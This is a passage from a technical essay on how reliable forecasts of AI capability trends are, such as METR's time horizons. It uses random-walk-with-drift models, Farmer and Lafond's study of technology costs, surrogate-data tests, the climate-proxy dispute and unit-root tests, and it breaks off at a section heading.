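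The forecast date for a one-month time horizon is much more sensitive to changes in the horizon's growth rate than to errors in its level. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the measured horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the time each doubling takes would delay it by 4.8 years. The two-year range, like METR's interval for the doubling time, leaves out future changes in the trend, which the researchers say are a large part of their uncertainty.

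### When the cause itself wanders

Even if compute drives the time horizon, the horizon need not return to a fixed line. Under the power law,

log Y = constant + γ log A + γ log C

so if log C is a random walk with drift, log Y will wander with it. Suppose that delays in building data centres leave total compute permanently one doubling below its old path. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so in Whitfill and colleagues' model the horizon would end up about one doubling below its old trend. It would stay about seven months behind, however long one waited.

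A forecaster who extended the old trend line would expect the time horizon to return to it, while one who followed compute would not. The relation between compute and the time horizon could then be real and useful even though both series wander, unlike Granger and Newbold's unrelated random walks. Economists call such series cointegrated. But the forecaster would also need a good forecast of compute, and the error band should include the uncertainty in that forecast. A real cause is therefore compatible with the random-walk view, and does not justify a narrow error band around a trend line based on dates alone.

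A real cause can also run out or change in strength. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, though they expect better algorithms to make up part of the difference. They think training models to act over many steps is more likely to speed it up, but they admit that the gains since 2024 could be a one-time boost.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

A more basic objection is that the time horizon may not measure any single ability. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that calling Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard would make little sense. It also argues that METR's tasks, all precisely specified and automatically checkable, are the easiest kind for companies to train AI on, so progress on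 them may reveal little about when AI will do original science.

In a reply in the comments, one reader compared METR's trend to the scaling laws for language models. Those laws also lack a first-principles explanation for why better text prediction goes with better performance on so many other tasks, but people still find them useful. On this view, the trend is useful as long as it keeps predicting performance on tasks like METR's, even if human time is not a deep measure of difficulty.

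The upward trend in METR's estimates doesn't depend on difficulty rising evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability with a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on both the tidier and the messier tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that other researchers found human time a poor predictor of AI success in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant work.

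Forecasts also depend on which humans are used for comparison, even within software. METR (2026) notes that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At one doubling every 207 days, that gap equals 1.3 to 2.4 years of progress. A forecast could therefore get the slope exactly right and still be two years off about when AI will match a particular group of workers.

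## The view that progress is a random walk with drift

On the third view, progress has an average pace but no fixed trend line to return to, so an unusually large or small gain shifts the expected path permanently. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the falling costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and tested whether they could predict the size of their forecasting errors.

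### Moore's law as a random walk

Moore's law is best known as the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, it holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Researchers had usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time. Farmer and Lafond instead used the random walk with drift, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ, where yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t and the drift μ is negative when costs fall. The shock nₜ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because the model uses the logarithm of cost, each shock multiplies the cost itself, so cost follows a geometric random walk.

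The estimate of the drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. When one adds up the changes, every value except the first and last cancels, so

μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) ÷ m

A fitted line uses all the points, but if the series is a random walk, the points between the first and last add no information about the drift. The choice of starting point matters, however, because the drift estimate is very sensitive to how much history the forecaster uses, as Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model*.

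### How the forecast error grows

The forecast for τ years ahead is yₜ + μ̂τ, the drift forecast. Its error has two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

The first part is the mistake in the drift, repeated every year. Since μ̂ averages m independent shocks, its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying by τ raises that to σ²τ²/m. The second part is the sum of τ future shocks, with variance σ²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

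forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks account for most of the uncertainty at short horizons. The two parts are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the drift.

If forecasters knew σ, they could divide each error by σ√(τ + τ²/m), and the scaled errors would follow a standard normal distribution. In practice they estimate σ from the same m changes, and sometimes the estimate is much too low, which makes the scaled error very large. The scaled errors therefore follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than the normal. With m = 5, 95% of them should lie within 2.8 of zero, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution.

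The Student distribution depends only on m, so it is the same for slow and fast technologies, steady and erratic ones, and one-year and twenty-year forecasts. Farmer and Lafond could therefore pool the errors from all 53 technologies. Their series often had only 15 or 20 values, too few to test the model on any one technology.

### The same central forecast with a wider band

For a line fitted to n points with independent deviations, the corresponding formula is

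forecast variance = s²(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² ÷ Sₓₓ)

where s is the typical residual, t is the date of the forecast, t̄ is the average date in the data, and Sₓₓ is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from t̄. The 1 represents the new point's own scatter around the line, 1/n the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term the uncertainty in its slope. There is no term for accumulating shocks, because in this model one year's deviation has no effect on the next.

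The table compares the typical errors from the two formulas for a record of 20 yearly values, with s and σ both set to 1.

| Years ahead | Fitted line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

The two models could have the same central forecast throughout. Their bands are almost equally wide one year ahead, but by year 20 the random walk's band is four times as wide as the other model's.

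Part of the gap comes from uncertainty about the slope. In this example, the standard error of the drift is about six times that of the fitted slope. Measuring more often would narrow the line's band but not the random walk's, because only a record covering more years makes the estimate of yearly drift more precise. If AI progress is a random walk, testing a hundred models released over two years still gives only two years of evidence about the pace.

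*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, fits two models to the number of international visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. Both the fixed trend and the random-walk trend gave growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, but the standard error of that growth was 0.009 million for the fixed trend and 0.039 million for the random-walk trend. The coefficients imply a typical error ten years ahead of about 0.3 million visitors for the fixed trend and 0.7 million for the random-walk trend. This difference remained even though the fixed-trend model allowed for autocorrelated deviations. The textbook recommends random-walk trends as safer for long-range forecasts.

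To find out which band is right, one has to count how often outcomes fall outside each, because checking central forecasts alone would not show this. According to *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a university teaching note, most economists think outcomes fall outside the fixed-trend model's 95% bands much more than 5% of the time.

Published AI forecasts have a similar problem. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon data, gives a 95% interval of March 2028 to May 2029 for a one-month time horizon if the trend is a straight line. If the trend is quadratic, the average forecast is November 2027, which is outside that interval. Each curve's interval is calculated as if that curve were correct, so neither interval includes the uncertainty about which curve is right.

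### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond backtested the model from every possible starting year for each technology. They estimated the drift and σ from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast the cost for each later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They used only five changes so that they would have many forecasts to test. Using more changes, up to 16, gave smaller errors, as expected if each technology's drift is roughly constant.

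The squared errors grew with time ahead roughly as τ + τ²/m, but they were about twice as large as the simple random walk implied. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed each change to include part of the previous year's shock:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

When θ is above zero, one unusually good year tends to follow another, so shocks build up faster. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors well at nearly every forecast distance. It widens long-range forecast bands by almost 40%. After this adjustment, the pooled errors came close to a single Student t distribution.

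To test whether chance could explain the remaining mismatch, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 copies of the dataset and repeated the forecasts on each. About a fifth of the copies fitted the Student distribution worse than the real data did when θ was 0.63, compared with about 1% or fewer when θ was 0.25. Using θ in the central forecasts as well reduced their errors by only a few percent, so autocorrelation mattered mainly for the width of the forecast band.

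This is good evidence that forecasters can estimate their own errors, with two reservations. First, Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched these same errors, so the bands' overall width was not a real prediction. The way errors grew over 20 years is better evidence, because adjusting one number could not make the bands fit every possible pattern. Second, the average θ estimated from the individual technologies was only about 0.25, so something else, such as drifts that changed over time, probably made the errors larger. Farmer and Lafond also doubt that one θ applies to every technology.

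The choice of technologies also favoured the method. The study began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. The test is therefore better evidence of how large the errors are when progress continues than of whether progress will continue.

Their forecast for solar panel prices shows how wide a realistic prediction interval can be. Prices had fallen about 10% a year, and continuing at that pace from 2013 would cut them by 82% by 2030. Yet the model gave a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, and its parameters imply a 95% interval from a 98% fall to a 38% rise.

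Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk also gave more accurate central forecasts than fitted lines on average, especially at short range. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, an earlier study by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) that used fitted lines, illustrates the difference. Solar electricity had recently become more expensive, so the study's forecast from 2009 began with a sharp drop back to the line. Ignoring the rise proved correct in that case, since solar prices did fall steeply over the next few years. This one success doesn't outweigh the average over dozens of technologies, but it shows that some deviations from the line do fade.

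### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law forecasts cost from the date alone. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because producers learn from experience. If experience does lower costs, a forecast based on cumulative production should be more accurate than one based only on the date.

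Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law for 51 products and technologies. The Wright's law forecasts were only slightly better, even though they used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

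Cumulative production usually grows so steadily that it closely tracks time. If it grows at a rate r, and ω is the percentage change in cost for each 1% increase in cumulative production, then cost changes by about ωr each year, which is Moore's law with drift μ = ωr. Each year's output is small relative to the total, so even erratic production has little effect on the total's growth rate. An approximation by Lafond and colleagues implies that when production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of production.

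As long as compute grows steadily, Whitfill and colleagues' compute model likewise matches forecasts based on dates. The two methods will therefore tend to be wrong together, even if compute is the true cause of progress, so their agreement would be poor evidence for either.

Lafond and colleagues do not claim to show that production causes costs to fall. When they regressed cost on cumulative production in levels, about half of the regressions had a Durbin–Watson statistic below their R², which suggests a risk of spurious regression. This was one reason they used yearly changes. Nagy and colleagues had also tried a formula that combined time and cumulative production, which fitted past costs well but made large and erratic errors on later ones.

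Shared errors also limit what pooling can achieve. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, used forecasts from various past years to predict the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Both laws did better than expert judgment, and their ranges contained the actual costs much more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, probably because policies and markets had changed across the whole energy sector. When the same unexpected change affects six technologies, their results are closer to one test than to six independent ones. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers also warned that they had studied one period and a group of correlated technologies.

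### From yearly costs to AI benchmarks

The forecast variance formula is easy to adapt to irregular release dates. If the variance of a shock is proportional to the time between models, one can measure τ in years and replace m with the length of the record in years. The other differences between costs and benchmark records are harder to handle.

Costs are usually fairly direct measurements, in units such as dollars per kilowatt-hour, although Farmer and Lafond admit that some products, such as televisions, improved greatly in quality. Nguyen and Fithian emphasise that time horizons, unlike Moore's law, are statistical estimates. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing humans could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

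Measurement error can make a random walk appear to return to a trend. If the latest model's score is too high by chance, the next gain will probably look small, even though the model's true ability has not fallen back. If each score has measurement error with variance v, the variance of an observed change is σ² + 2v, and neighbouring changes have a correlation of −v ÷ (σ² + 2v). A forecaster who ignores this will overestimate σ and start from a noisy value. The best forecast starts between the latest score and the value suggested by earlier scores.

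This works against the positive autocorrelation in the cost data, which may not apply to benchmarks. Many of Farmer and Lafond's costs are averages over a year, and they note that averaging a random walk makes its changes autocorrelated. That effect alone would give a θ of about 0.27, close to the average for individual technologies. Benchmark scores are not averaged this way, because each belongs to a particular model with a particular release date, so forecasters should not simply reuse the value of 0.63.

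A frontier record cannot fall as a random walk with normal shocks can, so the lower end of its forecast band should stop at the current record, and the distribution of gains will be lopsided. Keeping only the best scores also favours models that were lucky in testing, which tends to make the forecast's starting point too high.

Costs can keep falling by a constant percentage, but a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a random walk in percentage points eventually produces impossible forecasts. Time horizons have no such limit in principle, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule and leaves out models with time horizons above 16 hours when fitting its trend. Removing the latest and highest values harms a drift forecast more than a fitted line, because the drift forecast starts from the last value. The study computes its error bands by resampling the models 10,000 times,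 which treats their deviations as independent, so the bands don't allow for accumulating shocks.

Some forecasting methods can handle series that level off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents one for technologies whose use follows an S-shaped curve. Its 90% interval for annual solar power supply by 2050 runs from about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a 16-fold range. However, the method forecasts how widely a technology is used, not how well it performs.

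The biggest obstacle may be the lack of independent records. Farmer and Lafond could check their error bands only by pooling data from dozens of technologies. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence used in AI forecasts, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, that testing methods changed, and that many observations depended on a few sources. The Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer* page describes a research programme's plans to collect data on how AI capabilities improve, which may eventually help. For now, a forecaster can use the random-walk formula for AI but cannot show that its error bands are as reliable as they were for costs.

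### Common ground with the other two views

Supporters of the random-walk view can agree with the sceptics that a high R² is no evidence that the record returns to a trend line, and that error bands based on such a line are usually too narrow. The two sides disagree about whether the average pace is informative. For costs, one can test this by comparing the estimated drift with its standard error, σ̂/√m, and 13 of the 66 technologies failed that test. A frontier record would pass too easily because all its steps are upward, so a more useful test is whether its past pace predicts its later pace.

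They can also agree with those who see real causes behind the trends. Growth in compute or research effort could determine the drift, and a forecaster with good reason to expect either to slow down should use a lower drift. Farmer and Lafond expect causal theories to improve on their own method eventually. Their formula assumes a constant drift and allows only for error in estimating it. They note that if the drift itself changes, squared errors can grow even faster than τ², and then the random walk's wide bands would also be too narrow.

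## Which surrogate series make a fair comparison

Simulated records can partly make up for the shortage of long benchmark records. If a fitted line forecasts simulated random walks as well as it forecasts the real record, its success on the real record is no evidence of a trend. The result of this test depends on how the analyst simulates the series, and a dispute in climate science shows how badly the test can go wrong.

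### The method of surrogate data

Theiler, Eubank, Farmer and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, set out the surrogate-data method for physicists who wanted to know whether irregular signals, such as brain waves and sunspot numbers, contained chaos. Ordinary autocorrelation can make the usual measures indicate chaos where there is none, so they compared each real signal with artificial ones that had the same autocorrelation but were otherwise random.

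For a benchmark record, the analyst would start with a null hypothesis, such as a random walk with drift, and generate many surrogate series that obey it on the real release dates. Every surrogate then gets the same treatment as the real record: the same cutoff, the same curve, the same forecast and the same measure of skill. If k of M surrogates score at least as well as the real record, then

p = (k + 1) ÷ (M + 1)

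is the chance of such a good score if the null is true. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, note that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 19 surrogates, since the real series then has one chance in 20 of coming first by luck.

The surrogate series also have to go through the same steps as the real data before the fit. Benchmark forecasters keep only the models that set a record, so the surrogates should be filtered the same way. The surrogates also need measurement error, because every real score has some. When chance pushes a real score off the trend, later scores tend to be closer to it, and if the surrogates had no measurement error, this return would be wrongly counted as skill in the fitted line.

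Theiler and colleagues also showed that failing to reject a null hypothesis can mean little. They took data from an equation known to be chaotic and deliberately sampled it far too often. The result looked like a sign of chaos, but the surrogates gave much the same result, so the test did not reject the null. With better sampling, data from the same equation differed clearly from their surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz make the general point that when a test does not reject the null, either the null is true or the chosen statistic is too weak to show that it is false.

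### Noise with no progress

The easiest null hypothesis to reject is that models never improve. Under this hypothesis, each release's score is a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the analyst keeps only the best score so far. The record still rises, because the best of many draws tends to be higher than the best of a few.

The expected number of records follows from symmetry. If every order of the scores is equally likely, the kth release is the best of the first k with probability 1/k. Adding these chances for N releases gives

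1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

which is about 5.6 for 150 releases. Most of these records come early. The last 100 of the 150 releases would set only about ln(150/50), or 1.1. Epoch AI's current trend line has 13 record-setters, all from a 21-month period that came after the index's older models, so pure noise is not a serious explanation.

The rise is also too large to be explained by luck in testing. If all models were equally able and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard errors above the models' true ability. On Epoch AI's index that is roughly 5 points, while the trend line rises 24. But rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that newer models tend to be better, which hardly anyone doubts.

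### Random walks without drift

A random walk sets many more records than noise does, because a walk that has just set a record is still close to it at the next step. *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (2008) proves that a symmetric walk of N steps sets about √(4N/π) records on average, however its step sizes are distributed. The paper gives the standard deviation as √((2 − 4/π)N). For 150 steps, the average is about 14 and the standard deviation about 10.

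Record counts vary so much among driftless random walks that they are weak evidence of whether a series has drift. The distribution in *Statistics of the Number of Records for Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (2020) implies that about one driftless walk in seven sets three records or fewer in 150 steps, while about one in eleven sets 30 or more. Thirteen records in 150 releases would be ordinary for such a walk, but fewer than one in 500 series of pure noise would have that many.

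Several companies compete for the AI record, so a single random walk may be the wrong model. *Record Statistics for Multiple Random Walks* (Wergen, 2012) studies the highest value reached by any of several independent walks, and finds that the number of records grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does for one walk. When the steps have finite variance, adding more walks raises the count only slowly.

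A driftless random walk is a weak baseline for a frontier record, because the record never falls. The chance that such a walk rises 12 times in a row is 1 in 4,096. The walk's running maximum is a fairer comparison, since it cannot fall either. But its expected height grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it tends to slow down, and a steadily rising record will look different for that reason alone.

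Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) that a forecast can beat the no-change forecast on a driftless random walk only by chance. Beating it on a benchmark record is therefore evidence of drift, but not of any particular line or curve.

### Random walks with drift

Surrogates with drift are needed to test whether curve fitting adds anything to the average past pace. The analyst should estimate the drift only from data from before the cutoff. A drift estimated from the whole record includes what happened afterwards, so a later slowdown or acceleration would look more ordinary than it was.

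The value of the drift doesn't affect a comparison between a straight line and the drift forecast, because both methods reproduce a straight trend exactly. It still matters for S-shaped curves and for any comparison with the no-change forecast.

The surrogates would show that a skill of zero does not separate success from failure. The table gives the fitted line's skill relative to the drift forecast, calculated from the two methods' typical errors on records of 13 equally spaced values. As before, φ is the share of a deviation that remains at the next step.

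| Process behind the record | 1 step ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | −50% | −8% |
| Line with deviations, φ = 0.5 | −6% | 9% |
| Line with deviations, φ = 0 | 21% | 31% |

On a random walk, a trend line typically does much worse than the drift forecast one step ahead, so a tie is a much better result than usual. The trend line loses slightly at that distance even when the record does return to a line, with half of each deviation surviving, so a forecaster who looked only at the sign of the skill would draw the wrong conclusion. The average scores for the different processes are closer together at 12 steps, and the score from one short record would vary widely around any of these averages.

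Shuffling the real record's gains also produces drifting surrogates. Each shuffled series starts and ends where the real one does, never falls, and has the same mixture of large and small gains. Schreiber and Schmitz call such series constrained realisations and prefer them for testing because the analyst doesn't have to fit a model first. If the line forecasts the real series better than it forecasts nearly all the shuffled ones, large gains probably tend to precede small ones, as they would in a record that keeps returning to a line. Because shuffling uses the gains after the cutoff, it tests only whether the order of the gains matters. The analyst would also have to adjust for the uneven gaps between releases.

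### Autocorrelated noise around a line

Under the last null, the record follows a fixed line and deviations from it fade, as trend forecasters assume. Rejecting this null would suggest that deviations last or that the line bends. The best evidence for a fixed line would be a record that is incompatible with a random walk with drift but compatible with this null. A short record may well be compatible with both.

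These surrogates need a value of φ, and estimates from short records are usually too low. Surrogates built from a low estimate return to the trend line too quickly, which makes the null too easy to reject. It is safer to repeat the test with several values of φ, up to about 0.9, and report how the result changes.

### The dispute over climate proxies

The closest precedent for such a test comes from the study of past temperatures. Thermometer records cover only about 150 years, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, ice cores and lake sediments. *A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies* (McShane and Wyner, 2011) tests whether real proxies predict temperatures better than random numbers do.

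They used 1,138 proxies and the Northern Hemisphere's average land temperature for each year from 1850 to 1998. They held out 30 consecutive years, fitted a regression to the other 119, and measured its errors on the held-out block. They repeated this for all 120 possible blocks. Because there were far more proxies than years, they used the Lasso, a form of regression that drops many of its predictors.

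The proxies beat the average temperature of the other years in only 57% of blocks, while a model based solely on temperature's own past beat the proxies in 86%. McShane and Wyner then replaced the proxies with 1,138 random series and ran the same procedure. The real proxies did better than series with weak autocorrelation, the usual comparison in climate research, but worse than random walks and series in which each φ matched that of a real proxy. The real proxies were not significantly better than either of the last two in any block.

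McShane and Wyner concluded that the proxies did not predict temperature significantly better than random series. They also found that 27 regression models with similar errors on the held-out blocks gave very different temperature histories for the past thousand years, so accuracy on held-out data could not show which history was right.

The journal published 13 discussions alongside the paper, several very critical. Smerdon (2011), in *Discussion of: A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies*, questioned the test's power, its ability to detect a real signal. He took 283 local temperature records and added enough noise to make them about as unreliable as proxies. These series contained real temperature information, yet they also predicted temperature less accurately than the random walks did. Simple averages of the noisy series still followed the hemisphere's temperature fairly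 well, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.62 for two kinds of noise. On this evidence, doing worse than a random walk doesn't show that a predictor is useless.

Tingley (2011), in *Spurious predictions with random time series*, attributed the apparent skill of random series to the Lasso. In his simulation, the temperature was a rising line plus autocorrelated noise, and the proxies were copies of that temperature series with more noise added. The Lasso often predicted better from random walks than from the noisier copies. Averaging the copies worked far better, with errors about 7.5 times smaller at one noise level.

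Kaplan (2011) explained why the random walks did so well. A regression on over a thousand persistent random series can fit almost any slow movement, so it effectively draws a smooth curve across the gap between the known years on either side. With so many series, the forecasts hardly depended on the particular random numbers drawn. Because the null was itself a skilful method of interpolation, Kaplan saw no reason to call the proxies useless for losing to it. He proposed combining the proxies with a model of temperature's own persistence and testing whether the proxies improved its predictions.

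In reply, McShane and Wyner (*Rejoinder*, 2011) objected that Tingley had set the Lasso's penalty in an unusual way, and that the usual setting halved its errors. They repeated their tests with other regression methods and block lengths and got the same results. But they agreed with Kaplan that proxies should have to add something to a model based on temperature's own past. They also accepted that power was low, which they attributed to the data, because 149 strongly autocorrelated years contain far fewer than 149 independent observations.

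Kaplan and Smerdon make the stronger argument about what the original test could show. But McShane and Wyner are right that low power justifies wide error bars and is not evidence for the proxies.

A surrogate test of benchmark forecasts could avoid Kaplan's objection. The climate test used random series to predict a real temperature record. A benchmark forecast uses only dates as predictors, so the random series would replace the benchmark record instead. The analyst would hold out the end of each series, where there are no later values to interpolate towards. Smerdon's objection still applies, so before drawing any conclusion from a failure to reject the random walk, the analyst should run the test on simulated records that do return to a line and count how often it detects the return.

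### Selecting benchmarks and curves

Comparisons with surrogates can also unfairly favour the forecaster. Benchmarks usually attract attention because scores on them have risen, and those on which progress stalls are less interesting to extrapolate. Researchers also replace benchmarks that models have nearly solved. A backtest on the remaining benchmarks therefore leaves out many cases in which a straight line would have failed.

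If ten measures each follow a driftless random walk for 12 steps, with a typical step of one point, the one that rises most will end about 5 points above its start on average. A forecaster who sees only that measure and extrapolates the trend will predict another 5-point rise over the next 12 steps, although the expected gain is zero. To account for this selection, the analyst can generate surrogates in groups of ten and keep the one that rises most from each group. Combining benchmarks, as the ECI does, reduces the problem, but someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include.

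Searching for a good curve has a similar effect. *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?* (Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin, 2003) examined 13 predictors of US stock returns from well-known academic studies. Eight had a t-statistic above 2. Six of the eight remained significant when Ferson and colleagues allowed for spurious regression but assumed that nobody had searched for good predictors. None of them remained significant when they allowed for a search as well.

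One predictor, based on two-month Treasury bills, would have stopped being significant if researchers had picked it as the best of only five candidates, even with almost no spurious regression. When the simulated expected return was strongly autocorrelated, the predictor was not significant even without a search.

Spurious regression and searching for predictors make each other worse because the most persistent series are most likely to produce a large t-statistic by chance, so searchers tend to pick them. The published predictors had a median autocorrelation of 0.95, compared with 0.02 for 500 candidate series that Ferson and colleagues chose at random. Benchmark forecasters also search when they compare starting dates, scales and curve shapes, and the benchmark records they use are much more persistent than monthly stock returns.

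Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, measured how often common ways of reporting results produce false successes. He simulated 100 random walks without drift, each 300 months long, along with unrelated predictors. He used software to train ten forecasting models on the first 240 months of each series and test them on the last 60. He did the same for 100 random walks with drift, and for 200 series in which one predictor did carry a signal. The table shows the percentage of series in which each way of reporting results would produce a success.

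| Rule for announcing success | Driftless walk | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of at least 0.5 on the test months | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| Best of ten models on the test months beats no change | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model chosen beforehand beats no change | 25 | 41 | 81 |
| Model chosen beforehand beats no change significantly | 0 | 5 | 36 |

A high R² is almost useless as evidence here, even on months the model has not seen. Even a single model chosen beforehand beats the no-change forecast by luck a quarter of the time. For the walks with drift, the last three rules gave 32%, 21% and 1%. Gogas counts all of these as false, but a model that picked up the drift could have beaten the baseline fairly, because the baseline was again the no-change forecast. This is a good reason to use the drift forecast as the baseline for AI benchmarks.

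The simulation also exposed a bug in Gogas's software. One of its statistical tests had wrongly identified a successful model in 22% of cases in one set of random walks and 32% in the other, and earlier checks against other software had missed the error. Forecasters can check for such errors by running their whole procedure on random walks before they trust its results on real data.

That procedure should include the forecaster's search. If the forecaster tried six curves and four starting dates, the analyst should try all 24 combinations on each surrogate and keep the best one. Schreiber and Schmitz add that the analyst must choose the measure of skill without looking at how the real data score on it, or the comparison is unfair.

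Stricter rules miss more real signals. In Gogas's simulation, with 60 months of test data, the only rule in the table that prevented false successes also missed 64% of the strong signals and 95% of the weak ones. Benchmark records have far fewer independent points to test on, so if a fitted line failed to beat drifting surrogates, that would be weak evidence against a real trend.

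## What unit-root tests can and cannot decide on short records

On a record of 13 or even 50 values, unit-root tests usually give the same result whether the true model is a random walk with drift or a fixed line. The two models differ only in φ, the share of a deviation that survives to the next step. The tests, which economists have had since the late 1970s, check whether φ equals 1, as it does in the random walk.

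### The Dickey–Fuller test

The test starts from the trend-stationary model, yₜ = a + bt + uₜ with uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + eₜ. Substituting the second equation into the first and subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = k₁ + k₂t + δyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where δ = φ − 1 and k₂ = b(1 − φ). The analyst regresses each gain on the date and the previous value. If the record returns to a line, a value that is high for its date tends to precede a smaller gain, so δ is negative. In a random walk, δ and k₂ are both zero and k₁ is the drift. The test statistic is the estimate of δ divided by its standard error, and a sufficiently negative value rejects the random walk. Dickey and Fuller (1981), in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*, added joint tests, which check the restrictions on several coefficients at once.

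The usual t table does not apply to this statistic. Under the random walk, the predictor yₜ₋₁ is the sum of all earlier shocks, so its spread keeps growing, but the standard theory assumes a stable spread. The fitted line also follows some of the walk's random movement, so estimates of δ are usually negative even when the true value is zero. *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* (Stock, 1994) reports that the statistic falls outside ±1.96 about 61% of the time in long random walks, compared with 5% for an ordinary t-statistic.

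Fuller's simulated tables give a 5% critical value of −3.60 for records of 25 values, −3.50 for 50 and −3.45 for 100. For 13 values it is about −3.9. If a record of 25 values gives an estimate of −0.35 for δ, with a standard error of 0.14, the test statistic is −2.5. That would be significant in an ordinary regression, but about a third of pure random walks give a statistic at least that low.

The basic regression assumes that the shocks are unrelated to one another. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test relaxes this by adding the last p gains as predictors:

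yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = k₁ + k₂t + δyₜ₋₁ + a₁(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + … + aₚ(yₜ₋ₚ − yₜ₋ₚ₋₁) + eₜ

Leaving out a lag that belongs in the regression can make the test almost never reject a random walk, even when the record isn't one. Gonzalo and Lee (1996), in *Relative Power of t Type Tests for Stationary and Unit Root Processes*, simulated records of 100 values that returned to a line, with φ at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring shocks. The test rejected the random walk in 16% of these records with one lag included, but in only 0.1% without it.

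But each lag leaves one fewer gain to fit and adds one coefficient. With 13 values, the basic regression estimates three coefficients from 12 gains, and a regression with four lags estimates seven coefficients from eight gains.

### The KPSS test

A Dickey–Fuller test presumes a random walk until the data show otherwise. Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin reversed this in *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity* (1992), and economists call their test KPSS after their initials. It splits the record into three parts:

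yₜ = a + bt + rₜ + uₜ

Here uₜ is a deviation that fades and rₜ is a random walk. The null hypothesis is that the steps of rₜ have zero variance, which leaves only the line and the fading deviations. The analyst fits a line, adds up the residuals to get a running total Sₜ, and computes

KPSS = ΣSₜ² ÷ (N²ω²)

where N is the number of values and ω² is an estimate of the residuals' long-run variance, which allows for autocorrelation. If deviations fade quickly, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and the running total stays small. In a random walk, residuals stay on one side of the line for long stretches and the total grows large. Values above 0.146 reject the fixed line at the 5% level.

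The test's weak point is the estimate of ω², which depends on how much autocorrelation the analyst allows for. Allowing for too little makes the test reject a fixed line merely because deviations from it fade slowly, while allowing for too much makes it rarely reject anything. *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (Diebold and Kilian, 1997) cites work in which Caner and Kilian found large errors of this kind in finite samples and no conventional way to fix them.

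When only one of the two tests rejects, the results agree on a model. When both reject, something else is probably wrong, such as a bend in the trend or too few lags. When neither rejects, as is to be expected with a short record, the record is compatible with both models. That result is not evidence for a mixture of the two, or for the one the analyst tested first.

### How little power the tests have

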